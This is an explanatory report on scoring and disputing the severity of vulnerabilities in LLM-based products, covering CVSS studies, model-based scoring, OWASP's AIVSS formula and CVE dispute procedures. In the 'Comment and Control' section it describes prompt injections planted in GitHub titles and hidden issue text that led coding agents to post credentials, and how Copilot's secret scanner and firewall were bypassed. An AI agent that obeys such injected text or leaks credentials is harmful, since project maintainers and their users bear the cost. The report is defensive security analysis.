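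Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed their severity rating for at least one. In total, 51 of the 118 ratings (43%) changed. Of those, 27 went up and 24 went down, so the participants hadn't become stricter or more lenient overall.

Raters probably disagree less about a typical flaw than they did in this study, because Wunder and colleagues chose metrics and flaws that experts had called troublesome. The participants also worked alone, but they reported that an assessment at work involves ten people on average.

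For LLM-based products, though, the study may understate the problem. It left out the metrics for impact, privileges and attack complexity because they depend too much on context, which for these products includes the tools connected to the model. Participants complained 67 times that they lacked the context to judge impact, compared with three times for user interaction.

People who had used CVSS for many years did no better than newer users, but people who consulted the official documents while scoring did better. About 30% had never read the documents.

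Some participants worked backward from the score they wanted. One admitted arbitrarily choosing Physical as the attack vector to force a minor weakness down to Low. Another minor weakness in the survey was a web server that reveals its software version, which most participants rated Medium even though the disclosure does no damage by itself. A leaked system prompt that contains no secrets is similarly hard to rate, because it might help an attacker but harms nobody directly.

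### What happens when a model does the scoring

NVD no longer scores every CVE, and bounty platforms receive more reports than their staff can handle, so having a language model do the scoring is appealing. Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *From Description to Score*, gave six models the written descriptions of more than 31,000 CVEs and compared the models' choices with the published CVSS 3.1 values.

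The best model, GPT-5, was right on 79% of metrics on average, compared with 57% for always guessing the most common value. It did well on user interaction (89%) but much worse on availability (68%). On attack complexity, it beat the most-common-value baseline by less than one percentage point.

Even at 79% accuracy per metric, GPT-5 probably makes at least one mistake on many flaws, because a base score needs eight choices. If its errors on different metrics were independent, it would get all eight right for only about 15% of flaws. The true figure is probably higher, since errors tend to cluster. A wrong choice also doesn't always change the severity band.

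The six models often made the same mistakes. All six scored availability incorrectly for 28.7% of the CVEs, and combining their answers improved average accuracy by only about one percentage point. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that a score is right.

Jafarikhah and colleagues mostly blame the descriptions, which often omit the privileges or configuration an attack needs. Their direct evidence is thin because it comes from asking GPT-4o why it had misclassified a small sample. But their explanation fits the EchoLeak case, where nobody could work out Microsoft's integrity rating from the CVE description.

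Models often misjudge severity even when given a complete report. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models on 240 complete reports from Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI and machine-learning software. The vendor and the finder had agreed on a CVSS rating for each report. The best combination of model and prompt got the severity level right for 49.6% of the reports, only about ten percentage points better than always answering Medium.

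Most of the errors were overestimates. Every combination scored at least 45% of the reports too high, and the worst did so for 91%. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 reports rated Low. Feng and colleagues suggest that one plausible route to serious harm is enough for a high score, while a low score requires ruling out every such route, which reports rarely do.

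They traced the overrating to three patterns. The models treated consequences that a report only suggested as if the finder had demonstrated them, took serious damage as a sign that scope had changed, and scored for the worst case when information was missing.

In one report, an attacker could overwrite files, and the finder noted that this might let someone plant login keys. The agreed rating recorded no loss of confidentiality because the flaw disclosed no data, but every model that gave a usable answer rated the confidentiality loss High.

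The explanation rests on a close reading of only four reports, and the main test used models that are now well out of date. A small follow-up with Claude Opus 5.5 suggests that stronger models still have part of the problem. It involved a flaw that let someone change an account's email address without entering the password. Opus reasoned that the attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, and scored the flaw 6.1. After the report was rewritten to separate the finder's claims from the observed effects, Opus scored it 4.2.

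NVD's score of 3.5 for this flaw isn't clearly better than the 8.1 that the vendor and finder had agreed on, which counts the takeover. FIRST lets raters count a reasonable final outcome, and a password reset is a plausible next step. Huntr and NVD published different scores for three of the four reports in the follow-up, so some of the apparent model error in the main test may be disagreement among people.

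People who report prompt injection flaws usually demonstrate something harmless and describe the real danger in prose. For example, Forever Security opened the Calculator app, and Tenable sent out a macOS system file. Raters will score such reports too high if they believe every "could lead to", and too low if they count only the demonstration. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored the file-overwriting flaw too low, at 4.0, because it based the score on the harmless file created in the test.

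Feng and colleagues propose that reports separate the capability the attacker gained, the effect the test produced, and the further consequences the finder expects. This makes a report easier to rate, because the rater can then score the capability, which in Forever Security's attack was the ability to run code on the victim's computer. Raters still have to judge how far to follow a chain of consequences in cases like the email assistant's stolen reset code.

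### How AIVSS calculates a score

OWASP's AIVSS is an attempt to build a scoring system for agents, on the premise that an agent's ability to plan, use tools and remember makes an ordinary flaw more dangerous. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to March 19, 2026, and the security vendor Spektion says it was still current in mid-2026.

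OWASP sets out the calculation in four steps:

1. Score the flaw with CVSS version 4.0. Scores from version 3.1, such as the two for EchoLeak, aren't valid inputs.
2. Rate the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors and add up the ratings. The factors are autonomy, access to tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory between sessions, changing identities, interaction with other agents, and the ability to modify itself.
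3. Choose a threat multiplier, which is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical.
4. Choose a mitigation factor, which is 1.00 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial mitigation and 0.67 for strong mitigation.

The formula adds an uplift to the CVSS score and then applies the mitigation factor:

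```
Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (Factor sum / 10) × Threat multiplier
AIVSS  = (CVSS + Uplift) × Mitigation factor
```

One of OWASP's examples is an assistant whose goal an attacker gradually changes through prompt injection, so that it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1, which is Low. The assistant gets 1 for language, context, unpredictability, opacity, memory and self-modification, and 0.5 for autonomy, for a total of 6.5. With a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation, the calculation is:

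Uplift = 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

AIVSS = 2.1 + 4.98 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1

The flaw's rating has risen from Low to High, but that depends on half a point for self-modification. OWASP gives the assistant full marks on this factor because it "updates its own goal state". But OWASP's rubric reserves full marks for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or that write and run code. An agent that can only update its prompts or configuration gets 0.5, which would lower the total to 6.0 and the final score to 6.7, a Medium rating.

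The CVSS part of the example is also doubtful. OWASP rated User Interaction as Active because the attacker has to hold a conversation with the assistant, but that metric covers only people other than the attacker. If nobody else has to take part, the right value is None, and the base score should be higher. Experts made this mistake in a published example, which suggests that other raters would find it hard to score consistently.

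### What changed between versions

In version 0.5, OWASP averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum, then multiplied the result by the threat multiplier. A score could therefore fall if the agent had few risky features. In version 0.8, the agent's features can only raise the score, and only the new mitigation factor can lower it below the CVSS score. OWASP also replaced one of the ten factors, goal-driven planning, with control through natural language.

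The table compares the versions on five of OWASP's examples that have the same CVSS score in both.

| Example | CVSS 4.0 | AIVSS 0.5 | AIVSS 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An injection makes an agent misuse its coding tools | 9.4 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| Malicious code in a library takes over the agent's computer | 9.3 | 5.0 | 9.7 |
| An insider poisons an agent's stored knowledge | 5.8 | 5.7 | 8.9 |
| Faulty logs make agents' actions untraceable | 5.3 | 4.8 | 8.3 |
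| An attacker gradually changes an assistant's goal | 2.1 | 3.0 | 7.1 |

The malicious library's score jumped because both the formula and the experts' judgement changed. In version 0.5, OWASP gave the agent a factor sum of 1.0, reasoning that this was a traditional software attack that the agent's abilities did little to amplify. In version 0.8, the sum for the same scenario is 6.5. Using the new sum in the old formula gives 7.7, and using the old sum in the new formula gives 9.4.

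Version 0.8 also separates the examples less well. Under CVSS, three of the ten are Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. Under AIVSS 0.8, seven are Critical and three High. OWASP advises treating scores within the same band as equivalent, so a team with these ten problems would have seven tied for first priority. The examples assume capable agents with no mitigation, and less capable agents would score lower.

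### Does AIVSS measure the flaw or the deployment?

Most of the ten factors describe the agent and how a customer has set it up. The same flaw would therefore score differently in an agent that needs approval for every action and in one that works unattended. OWASP accepts this and says a large uplift means that the deployment is the main source of risk. In that case, it advises restricting the agent's tools, memory or autonomy, because patching the underlying flaw would not materially reduce the AIVSS risk.

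That advice is sensible for prompt injection, which nobody can fully patch, but it makes little sense for a conventional bug, because an attacker can't exploit the bug once it is fixed, however autonomous the agent is. AIVSS is closer to the environmental metrics in CVSS than to a base score. A company could use it to compare its own agents, but a vendor that publishes one AIVSS score for all customers would have to choose which customer's deployment to score.

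The factors can also count the same harm more than once. In the poisoned-knowledge example, the CVSS score already includes a high loss of integrity because the attack permanently corrupts the agent's memory. OWASP then gives full marks for memory because the corruption lasts, for context because the agent relies on the database, for opacity because the agent can't see whether the content is sound, and for self-modification because the agent changes its own knowledge. Each full mark adds about 0.4 to the score, so dropping the last three would lower it from 8.9 to 7.6.

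Double counting matters most for flaws with low CVSS scores, because the formula adds part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10. A flaw that starts at 9.4 can gain at most 0.6 points.

If a model follows an injected instruction only occasionally, a CVSS rater may lower the score because the attack is unreliable, whereas AIVSS raises the score when an agent's behaviour varies. It is strange to rate an attack as more severe because it often fails, though unpredictable agents may well be harder to secure.

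Vendors can also dispute the mitigation factor. It multiplies the entire score, so partial mitigation caps a flaw at 8.3, below Critical, and strong mitigation caps it at 6.7, below High. OWASP tells raters to assume no mitigation unless they can demonstrate effective, validated protection, but its definition of partial mitigation includes unvalidated measures. A vendor could cite the defences that EchoLeak got past as partial mitigation, and a finder could reply that the attack proved them ineffective.

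OWASP calls the 0.67 floor provisional and plans to calibrate it as organisations report their experience.

### Two systems that answer different questions

Two other methods help organisations decide what to do about a flaw without rating its severity. One, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), is a decision tree. In the version used by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, an organisation asks whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether attackers could automate the attack, and how much control or information the flaw would give them. It also asks how much an attack would affect its mission and the public's well-being. The answers lead to one of four decisions, from fixing the flaw on the normal schedule to acting immediately.

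EchoLeak's values for the first three questions are no exploitation, automatable, and partial technical impact. Under CISA's tree, an organisation should then fix the flaw on its normal schedule, unless the effect on the mission or the public would be high, in which case it should fix the flaw sooner and involve its management.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also runs, estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a CVE in the next 30 days. In November 2026, its estimate for EchoLeak was about 7%.

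All of this is consistent with a Critical severity score, which doesn't depend on whether anyone has tried the attack. "No exploitation" in SSVC describes what attackers have done so far, while EPSS estimates what they may do next. The partial technical impact is also compatible with a high rating for confidentiality loss, since one stolen secret can be enough for that rating.

Both methods work better for software that customers have to patch than for a hosted assistant. Microsoft had already fixed EchoLeak, so customers had no repair to schedule. The fix also means the 7% figure can't be a Copilot customer's chance of losing data in November 2026, since an attempt using the original flaw should fail. EPSS also depends on records of past attacks, and Microsoft can notice an email that hijacks Copilot far more easily than outsiders can.

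A finding without a CVE has no EPSS estimate at all. That excludes LayerX's calendar attack, as well as most jailbreaks.

SSVC has an advantage for agents because it has assessors consider the deployment explicitly and produces a decision instead of combining everything into a number. OWASP is developing an SSVC method for assessing agents, to be used alongside AIVSS. It might prove more useful than AIVSS, since an organisation can restrict an agent's tools without first agreeing on whether the flaw scores 7.1 or 6.7.

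### How to tell whether a new score is better

There is no good evidence yet that AIVSS improves agreement or predicts harm. OWASP's account of the scoring method includes worked examples, but it neither reports a trial in which several people score the same flaw independently nor compares scores with later attacks. The studies of human and automated scoring described above tested only CVSS.

Raters may disagree more with AIVSS than with CVSS, because they have to make the 11 choices in a CVSS 4.0 base score and then 12 more, for the ten factors, the threat multiplier and the mitigation factor. Any dispute about user interaction or impact in the CVSS score also carries over into the AIVSS score.

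However, comparing only raters' final scores could make AIVSS look more consistent than it is. With a factor sum of 6.5 and a threat multiplier of 0.97, the formula shrinks any difference between two CVSS scores by about 63%. Two raters who were 1.8 points apart on CVSS, as Microsoft and NVD were on EchoLeak, would end up less than 0.7 apart on AIVSS if they agreed on everything else, even though they still disagreed about the flaw as much as before.

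A fair trial would therefore check both how close raters' scores are and whether raters rank flaws in the same order. Researchers could repeat the survey by Wunder and colleagues with prompt-injection reports, randomly assigning raters to CVSS or AIVSS and asking them to score the same reports again months later.

Testing whether the scores predict harm would be harder, because it would require records of which flaws attackers exploited and what the victims lost. For hosted products, much of that information belongs to the vendors.

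## How are disagreements over severity settled?

Most disagreements over severity are not settled. A finder who thinks a vendor has rated an attack too low can send better evidence, appeal, bring in a mediator, ask for a CVE or publish. Any of these may change what the vendor does, but none leads to a neutral party ruling on the correct score. The closest thing to such a ruling comes from the CVE Program's dispute procedure, which determines whether a vulnerability exists but not how severe it is.

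### One attack, three vendors

"Comment and Control" is an attack on three coding agents that work on GitHub, the site where many software projects keep their code. GitHub users open pull requests to propose code changes and issues to report problems. GitHub Actions, an automation service, can run a program whenever someone opens a pull request or an issue. Some projects use it to run an agent that reviews pull requests or sorts issues, and they give the agent credentials, such as the key used to bill its use of the model.

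The agent reads titles, descriptions and comments as part of its input, so a stranger's text can direct it. The agent can also run commands and post the results on GitHub, where the attacker can read them. In *Comment and Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026), the security researcher Aonan Guan describes finding the problem in Anthropic's agent, then testing the others with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University.

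Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for security flaws. Its code put the pull request's title straight into the prompt, did not limit the agent's tools, and passed all the run's credentials to the program that ran the model. When Guan wrote instructions into a title, Claude followed them and posted the project's Anthropic key and a GitHub access token in the pull request as a security finding. Google's Gemini CLI Action did much the same with an issue and its comments, and publicly posted its own key.

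GitHub's Copilot agent was harder to attack. GitHub removed credentials from the environment of the commands that the agent ran, scanned its code changes for secrets, and restricted its network connections. Guan got past all three defenses. Commands could still read the credentials from other programs on the same machine. Encoding the credentials as ordinary-looking text defeated the scanner, and the firewall had to allow connections to GitHub itself. Copilot placed four credentials in a public pull request. The instructions to do this were in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display, so the maintainer who assigned the issue to Copilot saw only a harmless request.

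The three vendors responded quite differently:

| Vendor | Response | Score | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rated it Critical, blocked one command, added warnings to the documentation | 9.4, raised from 9.3 | $100 |
| Google | Accepted the report | None given | $1,337 |
| GitHub | Closed the report, then reopened it | None given | $500 |

None of them issued a CVE or a security advisory at the time.

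### A stronger demonstration

GitHub first told Guan that this was a known issue without significant security risk, and that its staff couldn't reproduce it. Guan had reverse-engineered the program that runs GitHub's agent, and replied with the function that strips out credentials and the list of what it strips. GitHub had evidently meant to keep those credentials away from the agent's commands, so the attack had broken a protection GitHub had built. GitHub reopened the report and paid.

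Stealing more data would probably have achieved less. Extra proof that the file-name attack worked hadn't helped Tenable, because Microsoft had objected that the attack crossed no security boundary.

Which evidence helps the finder depends on the vendor's objection. If the vendor doubts that the attack is reliable, the finder can send a log of fresh trials. If the vendor doubts the impact, showing that the attack can read a test password planted in the finder's own account is more persuasive than showing that it can read a system file that every computer has. If the vendor blames the configuration, the finder can repeat the attack on a default installation, or admit that the attack fails there.

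GitHub still didn't concede that Guan had found a new vulnerability. It called the exposure "a previously identified architectural limitation" and described the $500 as thanks for a thoughtful report.

Anthropic's change from 9.3 to 9.4 means very little, though it looks like a finder winning an argument about severity. Both scores are Critical, and the 0.1-point difference is a fifth of the deviation that FIRST accepted when it tuned the CVSS version 3 formula. Guan gives no vector string, so readers can't tell which judgement changed.

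### Who was exposed

Outsiders usually propose changes through pull requests from a fork, their own copy of the project. Guan and *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* both point out that, by default, GitHub withholds a project's secrets from runs that these pull requests start. An outsider who attacks Claude Code Security Review can therefore steal a key only if the project's maintainers have chosen a trigger that gives outsiders' pull requests access to secrets. Guan writes that some projects do this but doesn't estimate how many.

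An attacker who can already write to the project doesn't need a fork. But they can often edit the automation and take the secrets directly, so the flaw gives them little more.

The default doesn't protect the Gemini agent, because it applies only to pull requests and this attack starts from an issue. Any public project that ran the agent on strangers' issues with a key available to it was a possible target. The Copilot attack also starts from an issue, but a maintainer has to assign that issue to the agent.

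Unlike most attacks that their finders call zero-click, the attacks on Claude and Gemini require no user action, because GitHub starts the agent without anyone asking it a question.

The only published score, 9.4, is for the attack that requires the most demanding configuration. CVSS allows such a high score because the base score ignores how common the required configuration is. The score is therefore not evidence that Anthropic's users were in more danger than Google's.

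The impact also depends on which credential is stolen. The access token that GitHub creates for a run normally expires when the run ends, so an attacker has to use it quickly. A model key works until somebody revokes it, and a thief can run up charges on it in the meantime.

### Why a 9.4 earned $100

The only report with a Critical score received the smallest payment, $100 from Anthropic. The amounts seem to reflect things other than severity. Anthropic offers $100 for reports that lead it to document a risk, and new documentation was a large part of its response here. Google's $1,337 is an old hacker joke (the digits spell "leet", for elite), and GitHub paid $500 as a thank-you.

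Whether to notify the public is another separate decision. One ground for a CVE is that people outside the vendor need to act, and here they did, whether the right score was 9.4 or 6. A project that had pinned Anthropic's tool to an older version would keep running that version until someone changed it. Projects that had run any of the agents on strangers' text had reason to replace their keys. Guan also advises Copilot users to look for hidden text in issues they've already assigned.

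The vendors had arguments for staying quiet. Anthropic stated that its tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", which implies that it never promised to prevent such attacks. An advisory also normally points readers to a fix, and Anthropic's fix blocked only the one command that Guan had used. Guan writes that another command gets the same information.

Neither argument is very good. Under the CVE Program's rules, vendors should assign a CVE whether or not a fix is available. And a warning added after a report doesn't help people who had already installed the tool. Security teams often learn about flaws from software that checks their systems against the CVE list. A team that relied on such software would have missed a flaw that the product's vendor considered Critical.

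### Appeals and mediators

Guan appealed directly to GitHub, which had rejected the report, and GitHub reversed its decision. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US agency wrote with the NSA and the Japanese, Dutch and British cyber centres, recommends that suppliers publish a disclosure policy and define how they triage reports and assign CVEs. If a supplier does this, a finder can cite its policy in a dispute, but the guidance is only a set of best practices.

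Guan reported the Anthropic and GitHub findings through HackerOne. Bounty platforms like this can mediate disputes. Their staff generally read the correspondence and ask the vendor to reconsider. But the vendor is the platform's paying customer and makes the final decision on the rating and the reward.

A coordinator has no such customer. The best known is CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps finders who can't get an answer from a vendor or who have found one flaw in several vendors' products. It passes technical details between the parties and can publish a note that includes each vendor's position. It normally publishes 45 days after the first report, with or without a fix, although it can change the date. It can't make a vendor change a score, but the prospect of publication means the vendor has less to gain by not responding.

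Comment and Control would have been a good case for a coordinator, because three companies had the same problem. Each company received a separate report and reached its own conclusion, so nobody had to explain why one vendor considered the flaw critical while another considered it a known limitation.

### What a CVE dispute decides

If a CNA refuses to assign a CVE, the finder can dispute the refusal first with that CNA and then with its Root. Many vendors come under MITRE, a US non-profit that runs one of the CVE programme's two top-level Roots and is also a CNA of last resort. After a valid dispute, MITRE can assign a CVE for another CNA's product.

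The original procedure, from CVE Program (2022), gave each level three business days to acknowledge a dispute and five more to decide it. If the CNA wanted an extension of more than 15 business days, the finder could go to the Root. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2025), the programme replaced this procedure in July 2025, after participants complained that it felt like a "black box".

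A 2026 dispute over ordinary software shows how this works in practice. It concerned curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices and whose developers are their own CNA. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, describes the dispute in *a CVE dispute*. Curl could accept a website's security certificate that it should have rejected, but only if the address began with a dot, which the internet's normal naming system doesn't allow, and an attacker controlled the server that the address led to. The developers fixed the bug in December 2025 but considered the danger too remote for a CVE.

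The finder took the case to MITRE, and the case reached curl on February 10. MITRE asked for the developers' reasons again in May and June, and they gave practically the same answer each time. On June 24, after 134 days, MITRE agreed with curl that no vulnerability existed.

curl grades its vulnerabilities from Low to Critical, and Stenberg describes this bug as "lower than LOW". MITRE calls this approach a "bug bar": the CNA assigns CVEs only above a certain level of risk. It adds that disputes are common where CNAs work this way. A bug bar turns a disagreement about severity into one about existence, which is the only kind that the procedure can decide. Stenberg's defence of the bar is that every curl CVE sets off work for security teams around the world. That is a real cost, but it's also an argument that any vendor could make about its own product.

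Researchers who report vulnerabilities sometimes win disputes with vendors. In January 2026 the CVE Board (2026), which governs the programme, discussed a case in which a vendor had denied that a report described a vulnerability. Another CNA took up the dispute on the researcher's behalf and eventually published the record itself. According to the minutes, the programme's 72-hour limit for assigning a CVE, which is often misunderstood, starts only once someone has determined that a vulnerability exists, so it doesn't limit how long the parties can argue over whether one does. Board members also complained that the parties still argue through long email threads among several organisations.

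A finder who spends months arguing that a vendor underrated an attack could win the dispute and still get a CVE with no severity rating. MITRE treats a successful dispute like any other request in its queue. As the CNA of last resort, it prioritizes covering many flaws over adding details to each, and NVD no longer scores every CVE.

### Disputed, rejected and hosted

A published record can also be disputed. A CNA can reject it, for example because it duplicates another record or no vulnerability exists, and must explain why. Alternatively, the record can stay up with a "disputed" tag and an explanation, which the programme's members have to display wherever they show the record. In a typical case given in the 2022 policy, a researcher reports a flaw, the vendor replies that the product is behaving as intended, and nobody can prove either view. Many arguments about prompt injection fit that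 description, and the tag is an honest way of recording them. But the tag can stay there forever, and in other minutes the CVE Board lists permanently disputed records among the problems that its policy hasn't solved.

Few CVE records are tagged as disputed. In runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), CVE Board member Tod Beardsley counted 40,480 CVE records labelled 2025, of which 120 (about 0.3%) had the tag in early January. CNAs had rejected another 18 after a dispute. Beardsley thinks most CVEs may be fine, but also suggests that the dispute procedure may be so tiresome that few people bother. The count leaves out cases where a vendor refused to assign a CVE, because a refusal leaves no published record to tag.

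The record for a product that exists only as a hosted service must have a tag indicating this. Customers can then see that the flaw existed but that they probably have nothing to install. The tag isn't allowed if the flaw also affects software that customers run themselves.

The vendor makes the first decision. Google may also make the second, because it is a Root in the CVE program and Roots resolve disputes within their own areas. MITRE is above Google in the program's hierarchy.

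The rules do place one limit on a vendor's control, which helps finders in secretive bounty programmes. Since August 2026, a CNA has had to offer a way to request a CVE without terms that restrict its assignment and publication. If a vendor accepts requests only from people who have agreed to keep quiet, it loses its right to decide first, and the finder can go to another CNA.

### Would Comment and Control qualify?

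Under the current rules, which took effect four months after Guan published, CNAs should treat a default setting as a vulnerability if it allows direct exploitation. They should not treat a change to the defaults as a vulnerability if an authorised user made it and it is well documented or commonly understood.

In the attack on Anthropic's agent, the tool's default let the agent run any command with access to credentials, which favours assigning a CVE. But an outsider could exploit this only in a project that had changed GitHub's default, which favours refusing one. The Gemini finding has a stronger case for a CVE because no comparable default prevented the attack. CNAs should assign a CVE when in doubt, so the difficulty of the question is not enough reason to refuse one.

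Under another rule, a component gets a single CVE only if there is no secure way to use it. Otherwise, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own CVE, which explains the pattern in the MCP dispute.

The rule on user changes would also help Anthropic in the Desktop Extensions dispute, to the extent that the dispute depends on users having turned off approval prompts. Anthropic's new warnings about Claude Code Security Review could also help it in future. A CNA may decide that a default isn't a vulnerability if it is consistently documented and widely known, though one updated page hardly meets that standard.

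### Publishing to put pressure on vendors

A finder can always disclose the flaw publicly, usually after a deadline. Without a deadline, a vendor that rates the flaw low could postpone the repair indefinitely while asking the finder to wait.

The largest test of this approach for LLM-based products was the Month of AI Bugs, in August 2025. Johann Rehberger, an independent AI researcher (Willison, 2025, *The Summer of Johann*), published 29 posts about attacks on agents, most of them coding tools. One stated aim of the series was to expose unresponsive vendors "to encourage accountability and timely action" (Embrace The Red, 2025, *The Month of AI Bugs*).

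Rehberger found vulnerabilities in every coding agent under review and reported them all to the vendors before publication. According to Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), many vendors fixed their flaws quickly, some within days, while others ignored reports for months and a few stopped replying. Some flaws were still unfixed when the series began.

Exact numbers are harder to give. In the list of posts in Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up*, two titles include the word "Fixed", both about the coding agent Amp, and two more include a CVE number, one for Claude Code and one for GitHub Copilot. These counts are minimums, since a flaw may have been fixed even if the post's title doesn't include the word. The posts also don't match flaws one to one. Four concern Windsurf, one covers "deep research" agents as a group, and the last demonstrates a virus that spreads between agents.

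The series also can't show how much the publicity achieved. The vendors that fixed their products within days did so after a private report, before any post appeared. Measuring the effect of the publicity would require knowing whether the vendors that had ignored Rehberger acted sooner after August than they otherwise would have.

Publication may expose users to more attackers before they have any protection. The added risk is probably smaller for prompt injection than for an intricate memory bug, because many injections are plain sentences that an attacker could write unaided once they know the route. But a good write-up explains the route. Guan published working commands, a test project and the observation that Anthropic's fix was easy to get around. Maintainers could learn from this that blocking single commands is futile and that they should list the few tools the agent needs, but the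 details were just as useful to anyone looking for projects whose maintainers had done nothing.

Publication is easiest to defend when users can act on it. A maintainer can switch off an agent or revoke its credentials the same day, and a company can disable a connector in an assistant it doesn't control. Users of a hosted product with no relevant setting gain much less. A finder can often give users most of the benefit by naming the product, the preconditions, the impact and the workaround, while withholding the text that makes the attack work. The vendor may then claim that the attack is unproven, and journalists and other researchers have less to check. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a few weeks while a fix is on the way, but not when the vendor has refused to make one.

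### When the law requires a report

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act takes part of this decision away from vendors. It covers products with digital elements sold in the EU, and its reporting duties were set to begin on September 11, 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send a fuller notification within 72 hours, and inform affected users. This duty has no minimum CVSS score, so it covers an exploited flaw that the vendor rated Low but not a 10.0 that only researchers have demonstrated.

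Severity does matter for a second duty, to report severe incidents that affect a product's security. But "severe" here describes the incident, such as one that has led or could lead to malicious code running on users' systems. The law doesn't refer to anyone's rating of the underlying flaw.

A further requirement, due to apply from December 2027, bears more directly on disputes between finders and vendors. Once a security update is available, the manufacturer must publish information about the vulnerability it fixes, including its impact and severity. The manufacturer still chooses the rating, but unless it justifies a delay, it will no longer be able to fix a flaw silently and leave the finder's score as the only public one.

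These rules fit some LLM-based products better than others. A desktop assistant or coding tool that people install counts as a product under the Act, as do the servers it needs to work. An assistant that exists only as a website may instead fall under other EU rules on incidents. A duty that begins when the vendor learns of an attack also does little if the vendor cannot detect it, such as when someone copies a key from a log that nobody reads.
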